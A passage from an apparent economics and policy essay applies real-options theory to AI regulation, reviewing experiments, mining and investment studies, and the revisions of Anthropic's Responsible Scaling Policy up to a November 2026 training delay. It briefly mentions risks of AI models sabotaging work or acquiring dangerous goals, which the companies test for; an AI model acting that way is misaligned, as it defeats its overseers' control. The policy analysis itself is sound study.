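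If the government had such capacity in the tutors example, and could stop their use after one period and hold the harm to 20, it would expect a benefit of 20 in the first period, a benefit of 14 in the second (a 70 per cent chance of another 20), and a harm of 6 (a 30 per cent chance of 20). Allowing the tutors now would then be worth 28, twice as much as the ban. Even if the attempt to stop might fail and leave the full harm, immediate use would still beat the ban as long as the attempt worked more than 22 per cent of the time. If stopping always worked but left a larger harm behind, immediate use would win as long as that harm stayed below about 67.

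Winter and Bullock's strategy is therefore very valuable against harms that build up slowly enough for officials to react, but less so against a harm that is done before anyone notices. They also treat the burden on companies as negligible, which is more plausible for reporting than for compulsory tests that could delay a release.

They object to stricter rules now for two reasons. Governments predict technology badly, as when the US Congress regulated home taping in 1992, just before personal computers made the law mostly obsolete. Rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them. In the condition above, r is low. They accept that a catastrophe of unlimited cost could in theory justify precaution even at very low probabilities, but reply that AI might also prevent catastrophes and that restrictions in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states.

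Precaution can be justified even if the possible harm is limited. If the harm from the tutors were 1,000 instead of 100, a one-period ban would be efficient at any chance of harm above about 2 per cent, instead of 25 per cent. A government that could not tell whether the chance was 1 per cent or 10 per cent would have good reason to ban first. The reply about authoritarian states is stronger. If the harm would spread from abroad anyway, a domestic ban gives up the benefits without preventing the harm, just as caution achieves nothing in Tan's model when the rival is certain to deploy.

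In their Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) combine the two views. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be close to existential. But they also treat each rule as an investment that contains options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, which obliges officials to monitor the results and reopen decisions. They discuss several methods, including break-even analysis, which finds how likely a harm must be to justify a rule. The 25 per cent and 2 per cent thresholds for the tutors are examples. This method suits AI because officials may be able to judge whether a probability is above a threshold even when they cannot estimate the probability itself. The combination works only if officials do reopen their decisions, because a cautious rule that nobody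 revisits costs as much as a permanent ban.

### Conditions for an efficient early limit

An early limit is most likely to be efficient when a large harm would remain even after a quick response, evidence will arrive while the limit is in force, and the government can lift the limit easily. Much of the harm must also fall on people outside the firms, since otherwise the firms would wait without being told to. The limit must also cover enough firms, at home and abroad, to prevent the harm. The table applies these conditions to four uses of AI. Its entries are judgements that better evidence could change.

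| Use of AI | Can society reverse it? | Source of evidence | Limit with the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a company's letters | Mostly, while staff keep the skill | Ordinary use | None beyond monitoring |
| Tutors in every school | Only for later pupils | Trials in some schools | No wide use until the trials report |
| Social media feeds written by AI | Partly, if habits have not set | Use by many people | Release in stages, with power to withdraw |
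| Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download | No, because nobody can recall the copies | Laboratory tests | No publication until tests are complete |

None of these cases supports a permanent ban on present evidence.

Early commitment can be efficient even when no lasting harm is at stake, as when racing firms would all gain from a joint pause or when fear of hold-up makes workers hide what they know. The parties in these cases would gain from a limit and may agree on one themselves. When the harm would fall on outsiders, such as future pupils, the firm and its customers may have no reason to ask for a limit, so it will usually have to come from law.

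## Experiments and investment data on how people and firms treat options

The models in the earlier sections assume that a firm knows the value of being able to decide later and acts on it. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories, where they can calculate the right answer, and in records of what firms did with mines, oil wells and factories when prices became less certain. More recently, they have studied how firms invest when AI affects their business. The evidence is indirect, because no study described here observes a firm refusing a limit on AI.

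### Learning to wait

*Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) turned McDonald and Siegel's investment problem into a computer game. A player watches the value of a project, V, which moves at random but tends to rise, and may buy the project at any moment for a fixed cost C. The opportunity can vanish without warning. As in the original model, the best plan is to wait until V exceeds C by a certain premium.

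An earlier version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports an experiment in which 69 people played 80 rounds each. When the best premium was low, players bought at close to the right value. When it was medium or high, they bought too early, although those with more reason to wait did wait longer. By the last 20 rounds they came close to the best plan, but they still responded too little to differences in volatility and the risk of losing the opportunity.

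The players learned through repetition, which few managers get. A firm may choose a customer service system only once in several years, and it rarely learns what would have happened if it had waited. If managers behave like players in the early rounds, they undervalue waiting. In the opening example, a ban costs the firm 50, but a manager who ignores the value of waiting puts the cost at 20 and would accept too little for signing. This evidence suggests that inexperienced firms would agree to limits more readily than the theory predicts.

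*To Wait or Not to Wait?* (2020) reports a later experiment with 185 students at the University of Trento. Each student first earned 100 units of experimental money and then had to choose how to invest it in a project with an even chance of success. Students could invest at once or bid up to 30 units for the right to see the result before investing. The right was priced at 20 units, which the students did not know, and anyone who bid at least 20 bought it at that price. About 21 per cent did not want the right, 39.5 per cent bid too little to get it, and 39.5 per cent obtained it.

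The average bid in each version of the game was between 17.5 and 21.2, well below the theoretical values of 28 and 40. But the theoretical values overstate what the students should have paid, because they include the profit available from investing at once and discount payoffs over one or two years, whereas the students waited 20 or 60 minutes. By Bernanke's bad news principle, the right to wait is worth the possible loss multiplied by its probability. The volatility used in the experiment implies a loss of about 35 in one version and 46 in the other. For a risk-neutral student who did not discount payoffs over so short a delay, the right to wait was therefore worth about 17.5 or 23.

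The average bids were close to these amounts. Students were also more likely to obtain the right when it was worth more, and 49 per cent did so in the high-value version compared with 29 per cent in the low-value one. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of undervaluation than it first appears, though the averages include many people who saw no use in waiting.

### Waiting with rivals

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) added competition to the same game. In the experiment, 72 students played 10 rounds alone and then 25 in randomly formed groups of three. Each player had a private cost between 50 and 80, and the first to buy took the whole project. The project's value followed one of two random processes. A lone investor would do best to wait until the value was 50 per cent above cost under the process half the students faced, and 80 per cent above cost under the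 other.

A lone player with a cost of 65 should therefore wait until the project is worth 97.5 or 117, depending on the process. With two rivals, the same player should buy at 70 or less in either case. The students moved in the predicted direction. Playing alone, they again bought too early, at median values of about 80 and 87. In groups of three, the median fell to 66 or 67, and the choice of random process no longer had a detectable effect. The player with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time.

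These results support the earlier claim that a close race removes most of the value of waiting. If they carry over to AI developers, a developer whose rivals have similar models has a weak case for citing uncertainty as its reason to refuse a limit. The students also accepted smaller margins as the rounds went on, although the theory predicts stable behaviour. Repeated exposure to rivals made them hurry more, while people who played repeatedly without rivals learned to wait.

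The experiment leaves out two features of the AI race. The software did not let anyone buy at a value below cost, so the experiment could not show whether rivalry pushes people into expected losses, as in Tan's suicide region. The players also had no way to agree to hold back together, so the results don't show how they would have treated a limit that bound all three.

### Paying to keep doors open

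People can also overvalue options. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, ran four experiments on a computer game with three doors. Each door led to a room where every click paid a small random sum. Players had a fixed number of clicks, usually 100, and moving to another room used one up. In one version, the doors stayed open. In the other, each click shrank the two doors a player was not using, and a door left unused for 15 clicks disappeared for good. One click on a shrinking door restored it.

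In the first experiment, with 157 players, the three rooms paid the same on average, so a player who knew this would pick one room and stay. Players switched rooms an average of 16.70 times when doors could disappear and 7.47 times when doors could not. They lost 14 per cent of their possible earnings by switching when doors could disappear, compared with 8 per cent when doors could not. Some of the switching was sensible, since players had to learn what each room paid. In the second experiment, with 105 players, Shin and Ariely told some players that the averages were identical and let others practise first. Neither change removed the effect of disappearing doors. A third experiment charged three cents for every switch, and players still switched more when doors could disappear.

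Shin and Ariely's fourth experiment, with 91 players, tested why. Some players could bring back a lost door for a known fee. A player who can reopen a door for free has the same choices as one whose doors never close, so the two should behave the same way.

| What happens to a neglected door | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| It stays open | 6.06 |
| It disappears for good | 12.76 |
| It disappears, and reopening is free | 10.38 |
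| It disappears, and reopening costs 6 cents | 13.00 |
| It disappears, and reopening costs 30 cents | 12.12 |

Players who could reopen doors for free still switched far more than those whose doors stayed open, and the size of the fee made no significant difference. Shin and Ariely conclude that an aversion to losing options explains this behaviour better than a wish for flexibility.

If this applies to firms, it would weaken one of the tests proposed earlier for telling option value from other motives. In the models, a firm loses nothing by accepting a limit it can leave at any time for free, so a refusal must have another cause, which could be loss aversion. An executive might resist giving up a right to use AI even with a free way out, and might spend money on unpromising AI projects because a contract or rule threatens to close them off.

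The experiments on waiting and on doors seem to conflict, but they gave players different tasks. Players in the waiting games kept their option until they used it and had to resist the temptation to do so, while players in the door game had to act to keep an option from disappearing. A company may therefore adopt AI too early and also demand too much for a promise not to adopt it. No experiment described here tests this directly, but one could ask some participants to buy a right to decide later and others to sell the same right, then compare the prices.

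In these experiments, the stakes were small, the players were mostly students, and each decided alone. Companies have advisers, budgets and committees, which can correct a mistake or entrench it. Data on real investments show whether firms follow the theory more closely when the stakes are larger.

### Mines and wells

A mine is a good test of real options theory because its owner can close it when prices are low and reopen it later, paying each time. In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano (1999) followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They estimated how the chance of a mine being open depended on the gold price, its volatility, interest rates, the mine's own costs and whether it was open the year before.

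A gold mine that was open one year had a 91.5 per cent chance of being open the next, while a closed mine had a 16.0 per cent chance. Real options theory predicts this when switching is costly, because an owner who pays to close or reopen may soon regret it. The gold price fell from about $470 an ounce in 1988 to $330 in 1993, and the share of usable mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 per cent. When the price recovered, few of the closed mines reopened.

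An increase of one standard deviation in volatility also raised an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5 to 94.0 per cent, which means nearly a third fewer closures. Moel and Tufano use this result to distinguish real options theory from a simpler theory in which managers compare expected revenue with cost each year, since volatility would not affect that comparison. Real options theory also predicts that volatility makes owners slower to reopen closed mines. The estimates were consistent with this prediction but not statistically significant, perhaps because the sample included only 10 reopenings for economic reasons.

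Moel and Tufano also found that a firm's decision to close a mine depended on how profitable its other mines and businesses were, which should be irrelevant to the option. They suspect that this reflects how companies allocate capital internally. A firm's stated reasons for keeping an AI project, or for refusing to rule one out, could likewise depend on its internal budget.

The gold study cannot fully separate volatility from other changes in the market, because every mine faces the same gold price. In a 2014 study of oil drilling in Texas, Kellogg compared drilling with the volatility that traders expected, which he inferred from the prices of options on oil futures. When expected volatility rose, firms cut drilling by about as much as is optimal under the theory, and Kellogg estimated that ignoring volatility would have cost them significantly. Traders' expectations explained drilling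 better than past price movements did, so the firms were looking ahead.

The results for copper mines are less consistent. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* reports that Canadian copper mines added capacity at about the trigger prices the theory implies. But Slade (2018) found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment in copper mines and lowered the price at which many of them went ahead. One possible reason is that a mine takes years to build. A firm that waits for a high price may miss it, while a firm that starts early may still be able to stop partway. The same reasoning would apply to data centres.

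Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, found that nearby companies' decisions were as important as volatility in explaining when a firm drilled natural gas wells in North American shale fields. To separate influence from coincidence, the researchers used local differences in neighbours' projects that did not depend on the firm itself. A neighbour's well may reveal what the ground holds, so a firm that follows may be learning as well as imitating. Firms that watch their competitors adopt AI may also be collecting information, and a limit that stops every firm at once would cut off that source.

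### Firms in general

Outside mining and oil, researchers rarely know the price of the asset behind an investment, so they study how whole companies respond to uncertainty. Nicholas Bloom, Stephen Bond and John Van Reenen (2007) examined a panel of British manufacturers and measured uncertainty by the volatility of each company's share returns. Companies invested more when demand for their products rose, but those facing more uncertainty increased investment less. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty typically halved the first-year response.

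Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion (2016) measured uncertainty about government policy with an index based on newspaper coverage. US companies invested less when policy was uncertain, and the effect was stronger for those whose investments were harder to reverse. This fits the theory and is evidence of the cost of legislative delay that Rinehart acknowledged.

Uncertainty often rises in recessions, when companies would invest less anyway. Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen's comparison between companies, and Gulen and Ion's between reversible and irreversible investments, reduce but do not remove this problem. Stein and Stone (2013), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D*, addressed it by using companies' differing exposure to energy and currency prices. High oil prices hurt airlines and help refiners, but volatile oil prices make the future less certain for both, and neither affects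 retailers much. Changes in volatility can therefore separate the effect of uncertainty from that of good or bad news. Stein and Stone found that uncertainty reduced capital spending and hiring but increased spending on research and development. The contrast resembles Tewari's distinction between full deployment and pilots.

The field studies support the premise that many firms value being able to decide later and hold back more when a choice is harder to undo. They do not show why a firm refuses a commitment. The owner of a gold mine, for example, decides alone whether to close it, with no other party offering higher pay or threatening a strike to get a promise. The cleanest tests also rely on traded commodities, whereas AI use has no futures market from which an outsider could estimate its expected volatility.

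### Exposure to AI and investment

Tewari summarises two recent studies that apply real options theory to AI. Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared companies by how much of their workforce's activity generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, the more exposed companies reduced investment. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the value of waiting, since companies did not yet know how productive the technology would be. Yue and Zhou (2025) examined the links between AI investment, exposure to uncertainty, organisational learning and company valuation. Tewari counts their work as further evidence that uncertainty can reduce investment that is hard to reverse.

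Tewari's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Exposed companies might also have invested less for reasons other than waiting to learn. For example, their existing business might have looked less valuable once AI could do part of it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether investment recovered once companies had learned more.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, November 2026) found a different pattern. It measured US companies' exposure to AI use by how closely their share prices moved with growth in weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. A company one standard deviation more exposed to AI use in general had about 9.15 per cent higher growth in capital spending.

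Borri and colleagues also measured exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with outside tools. This exposure had no significant link to capital spending once they allowed for exposure to AI in general, but it predicted hiring. Compared with similar companies in the same industry, a company one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.11 per cent lower growth in job postings over the next six months, and 3.20 per cent lower growth over nine. They then used the release of Anthropic's Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025 as a natural experiment. Before the release, job postings at exposed companies followed the same path as at other companies. In the six months after it, growth in postings was 4.73 per cent lower for each standard deviation of exposure, with the fall concentrated in junior positions.

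Gandhi and colleagues' result and this one could both be true. Companies that did not know in late 2022 what AI would do for them may have known by 2025 and started to invest, as a firm protecting an option should. But Gandhi and colleagues measured exposure by the tasks that workers perform, while Borri and colleagues used what investors appear to believe. A company whose shares rise when AI use grows may sell chips, power or software to AI users, and it would invest more for that reason. The 9.15 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that users of AI have stopped waiting to invest.

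The fall in junior hiring is also ambiguous. A company that expects agents to improve may leave a post empty for a year, because hiring someone and then dismissing them is expensive. Or it may already have given the work to an agent. Only a company doing the former is waiting, and even waiting can be hard to reverse, because a company that trains no junior staff will later lack experienced ones. Advertised wages did not fall, so this study found no sign that the threat of agents is lowering pay, as Arnoud found for earlier kinds of automation. However, pay in new advertisements may change more slowly than the terms existing workers can negotiate.

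### What holds firms back

If the value of waiting explains slow adoption, firms should say they are waiting to learn more. But in a US Census Bureau survey that Bonney and colleagues reported in 2024, the most common reason for not using AI was that it did not apply to the business. This answer means the firms expected little from AI, and on its own it is not evidence that they were delaying to preserve the option of adopting later. Fewer firms may give this answer now, because AI has improved greatly since then. Tewari reports that 2026 surveys by Yotzov and colleagues and by Bonney and colleagues found that adoption was spreading fast but differed widely with a firm's size, sector and management practices.

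Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, offers an explanation for such differences that does not depend on waiting. Companies that moved to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic had to buy digital systems and hire people who could run them, and generative AI builds on both. Schubert compared companies whose competitors for staff put different amounts of pressure on them to allow remote work. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of remote job postings in 2021 and 2022 increased the share mentioning generative AI by 0.4 points over the next two years. On this account, a late adopter may lack the necessary systems and staff. Such a company might have little present use for AI and still refuse to rule it out, so slow adoption alone does not show why it refuses.

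Survey answers about barriers to adoption are also weak evidence about commitments. A manager who says that the technology is too uncertain to adopt is talking about a purchase, not a promise to others. The same manager might readily sign a limit on its use or fight it hard, and the answer would not show which.

### The computing contracts

AI developers have made very large financial commitments. In its November 2026 securities filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Earlier that year, it had dropped its safety policy's unconditional promise to pause. It seems strange that a company would give up so much financial flexibility while keeping its freedom over how it develops and releases AI.

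A small example shows how the two choices can fit together. Suppose a developer is considering a new use of its models that needs computing capacity costing 40 today. Next year it will learn whether customers will pay 70 or 30, with equal probability. If the price of capacity stayed at 40, the developer would wait, buy only if customers would pay 70, and expect to gain 15. But if it expects a shortage to push the price to 60, waiting is worth only 5. Signing now is worth 10, the average revenue of 50 minus the cost of 40, so it signs.

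Before the developer signed, a promise never to offer the use would have cost it 10. Once it has signed, it owes the 40 regardless, so the promise would cost it the full expected revenue of 50 if the capacity then stood idle. Sunk spending on capacity can therefore multiply the value of being free to use it. The increase depends on what else the developer can do with the capacity, as the table shows.

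| Value of the capacity in another use or on resale | Cost of the promise after signing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 15 |
| 60 | 5 |

If the shortage arrives and other customers will pay 60 for the same capacity, the promise costs the developer only 5. A developer that is turning customers away for lack of computing power cannot easily argue that its contracts prevent it from giving up one use. That argument is much stronger after demand has been lower than expected, or against a broad limit, such as a pause in training, that would idle much of the capacity at once.

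The contracts also weaken the common argument that AI's future value is too uncertain for any binding promise, because a developer that makes this argument has signed binding contracts that pay off only if that value is high. By Bernanke's reasoning, a computing contract is a mistake if demand turns out weak, and a limit on use is a mistake if demand turns out strong. A developer confident of strong demand would therefore sign the contract and refuse the limit, even if it placed no value on waiting. The developer's best reply is that chips can serve almost any use. It may be confident about total demand but not know which uses it will come from, and a contract for capacity leaves the choice of uses open while a limit narrows it.

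These explanations predict different behaviour. A developer that is protecting its choice among uses should accept little money to give up a few narrow ones, because it can move the capacity elsewhere. One that expects every use to be profitable should ask for roughly the forecast profit on each use it gives up. The spending total in a company filing is consistent with both explanations and doesn't show how much of the spending the company could cancel, postpone or pass on to others. To work that out, an outsider would need the exit terms of the contracts and the price at which the developer could resell its capacity.

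In the example, a use is worth only 10 to the developer before it signs for capacity, but afterward the developer would pay up to 50 to keep it. A developer that expects demands for limits after signing therefore faces a form of hold-up and has reason to settle the terms of use first. That is also when a limit would be cheapest for the people asking for it.

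## AI developers' safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set limits on its own work in September 2023. It has published every revision since, with notes on what it changed and why, so readers can trace how the company treated an early commitment as the time to keep it approached.

### A promise to pause, with blanks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The original version matched levels of model capability to sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment was conditional, because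 it required nothing of the firm until a model came near that level.

Anthropic described the safeguards for the nearest levels in detail and deliberately left those from ASL-4 upward largely undefined. In a post explaining its latest rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had hoped to fill them in once it better understood what such models could do. The firm therefore kept the right to decide the most expensive terms later. Myers's exception for promises that are unlikely to hurt also applied, because in 2023 large language models were little more than chat programs and a costly pause was several generations of models away.

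In its 2023 text, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. A commercial competitor with weak safeguards did not qualify as such an emergency.

The promise did change what the company built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model writes for content about chemical and biological weapons. It turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost. But meeting a standard at reasonable cost does not test a promise to pause, because the firm never has to choose between pausing and breaking the promise.

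### How the terms loosened

The second version of Anthropic's policy, of October 2024, widened the escape clause. Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The trigger was now a careless competitor, which is common in a competitive industry, rather than a rogue state in an emergency.

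The same version relaxed the rules on testing. Anthropic raised the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also dropped specific rules, such as using 1 per cent of computing power to draw out a model's abilities during tests. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had recently fallen short of the old rules in small ways. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show what it can do. The company judged the risk minimal and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. It argued that rushing tests makes them worse, which is plausible, but it was also relaxing a rule it had found hard to keep.

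Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, which left no deadline for defining them. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that the ASL-3 security standard must stop. It reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft.

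Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with its main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels.

### What version 3.0 replaced it with

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. For each capability threshold, the company now lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, alongside those it thinks the whole industry should take. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

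Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations to the industry differ most on AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. At that point, Anthropic's plans include ambitious security research, central logs of all important development work, systematic checks of how its models behave, and published reports with outside review. Its recommendation to the industry is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by the most powerful states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe, that insiders up to the chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models have not acquired dangerous goals.

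Anthropic replaced the limit with more disclosure duties. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It must obtain an outside review when a report on a highly capable model leaves out a lot. If it justifies going ahead mainly by the danger that other developers' models already pose, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, which makes it harder to use that justification unnoticed.

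Anthropic kept some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
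| Rivals are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction in risk |
| A rival has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

By keeping its promise for when it is ahead, Anthropic can lose no more than its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects that lead to be less than a month. With a lead that short, a developer will rarely have clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up, so the promise may never take effect.

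Anthropic's promise for when rivals are careful applies only if all of them are, so a single careless developer releases Anthropic from it. The competitor-contingent limit described earlier binds a firm as soon as its rival signs, whereas this promise binds Anthropic only if it sees strong evidence of its rivals' safeguards. If two developers both made this promise, they would have to keep strong safeguards that both already had, but neither would have to introduce them if both lacked them.

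Anthropic judges for itself which situation it is in, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that AI safety is a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

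In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put illustrative numbers on this reasoning. If a developer sees an 80 per cent chance that things go well when it moves fast, and a 60 per cent chance when another developer does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The arithmetic is sound, but any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can use it. If two developers each make these estimates about themselves and the other, both will race, and at least one is wrong. Tan found the same pattern in his model of states, where a state that trusts its own system slightly more than its rival's deploys sooner.

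Anthropic also argues that it has proved hard to tell whether a model has crossed its thresholds. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that they are safe, but passing these tests does not show that they are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A conditional commitment works only if someone can tell when its condition has been met. By Bernanke's reasoning, waiting is valuable only if the uncertainty is resolved in the meantime, and here it was not resolved in time.

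A threshold that is hard to assess also creates a bad incentive. Under the old policy, Anthropic itself decided whether a model had passed a level, and a positive finding could have stopped its work. When it was unsure about ASL-3, it erred on the side of caution, though the safeguards were manageable. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. To its credit, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which is close to what a positive finding would have required. But a firm in this position has a reason to keep finding that its models fall just short of the threshold, and it has much less reason to do so if the policy doesn't require a pause.

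Some safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND judged that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rewrote the policy openly instead, arguing that easy definitions would defeat the policy's purpose.

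### The case against the rewrite

Anthropic's best defence against the charge that it broke a promise is that it withdrew the promise before it came due, but that is weak comfort to anyone who relied on it. Suppose that a developer would lose 100 by pausing as promised, 60 in trust by breaking the promise once it came due, and 15 by rewriting it in advance. The developer would never pause, because it would lose less by breaking the promise. It would leave the promise in place only while the chance of its coming due was below one in four, and rewrite it once the chance was higher.

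The timing fits this account, since the company said in February that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels. But the date would be the same if the company had an innocent reason, having learned that the promise would do no good and promptly said so. The date therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

Critics also object that Anthropic can revise its commitments at will. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It issued four versions in the first 20 months and five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the recent changes were small, and one slightly tightened the limits on the company by letting the Trust request outside review of Risk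 Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still contains an appendix on competitors.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026, made a small change that matters for the option-value account. It states explicitly that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic gave up its duty to pause but kept the right to do so, which is close to the definition of a real option.

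### November 2026

Within nine months, the company had to decide whether to use that right. In early November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR attributed much of the gain to help from AI. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

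Once Anthropic met the threshold, it was expected to complete the security projects, logs and reports in its own plans, but it did not have to stop training. Under the 2025 text, it would have had to show adequate safeguards, halt training or invoke the clause about rivals. Anthropic declared the threshold met once doing so no longer risked a compulsory pause, which is some evidence that the earlier policy had given it an incentive not to.

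On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a set of voluntary steps that included delaying the pretraining of the company's next model. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic moved it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The purpose is to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. News reports described the steps differently, and the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to the model's release rather than its pretraining.

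Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's CNN report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the pause in model launches among the company's voluntary steps but gives no length for it. Only the pretraining delay has a stated minimum and a date for review.

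The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes a law. The essay rejects a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo outside testing and auditing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The other two principles are a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors and a power to block models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

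For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Anthropic will meanwhile experiment with a 14-day wait on its own.

Critics thought these steps much too small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström assumes, generously, that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. A 14-day wait for each would delay them by a total of 12 weeks.

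Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a more detailed estimate from the AI Futures Project. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide ranges, but they suggest that the six-week delay, the most prominent measure, has the least effect.

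Lifland also doubts that thresholds can play the role the essay gives them, and prefers a cap on the computing power that developers spend on AI research. Anthropic itself had written in February that the science of testing could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. A government agency would have less stake in the result than the company, but it would have to rely on the same ambiguous tests.

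### What other developers reserve

Like Anthropic, the other large developers want a way out of their safety commitments. They wrote exit clauses in 2025, and whether a developer can use its clause depends on what rivals do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with a dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. With two developers, the last condition means OpenAI can lower its safeguards to just above a careless rival's level, but no further.

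In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presents some measures as recommendations to the whole industry. It reasons that these measures protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Anthropic did something similar a year later, when it moved its most demanding measures into a separate list for the industry.

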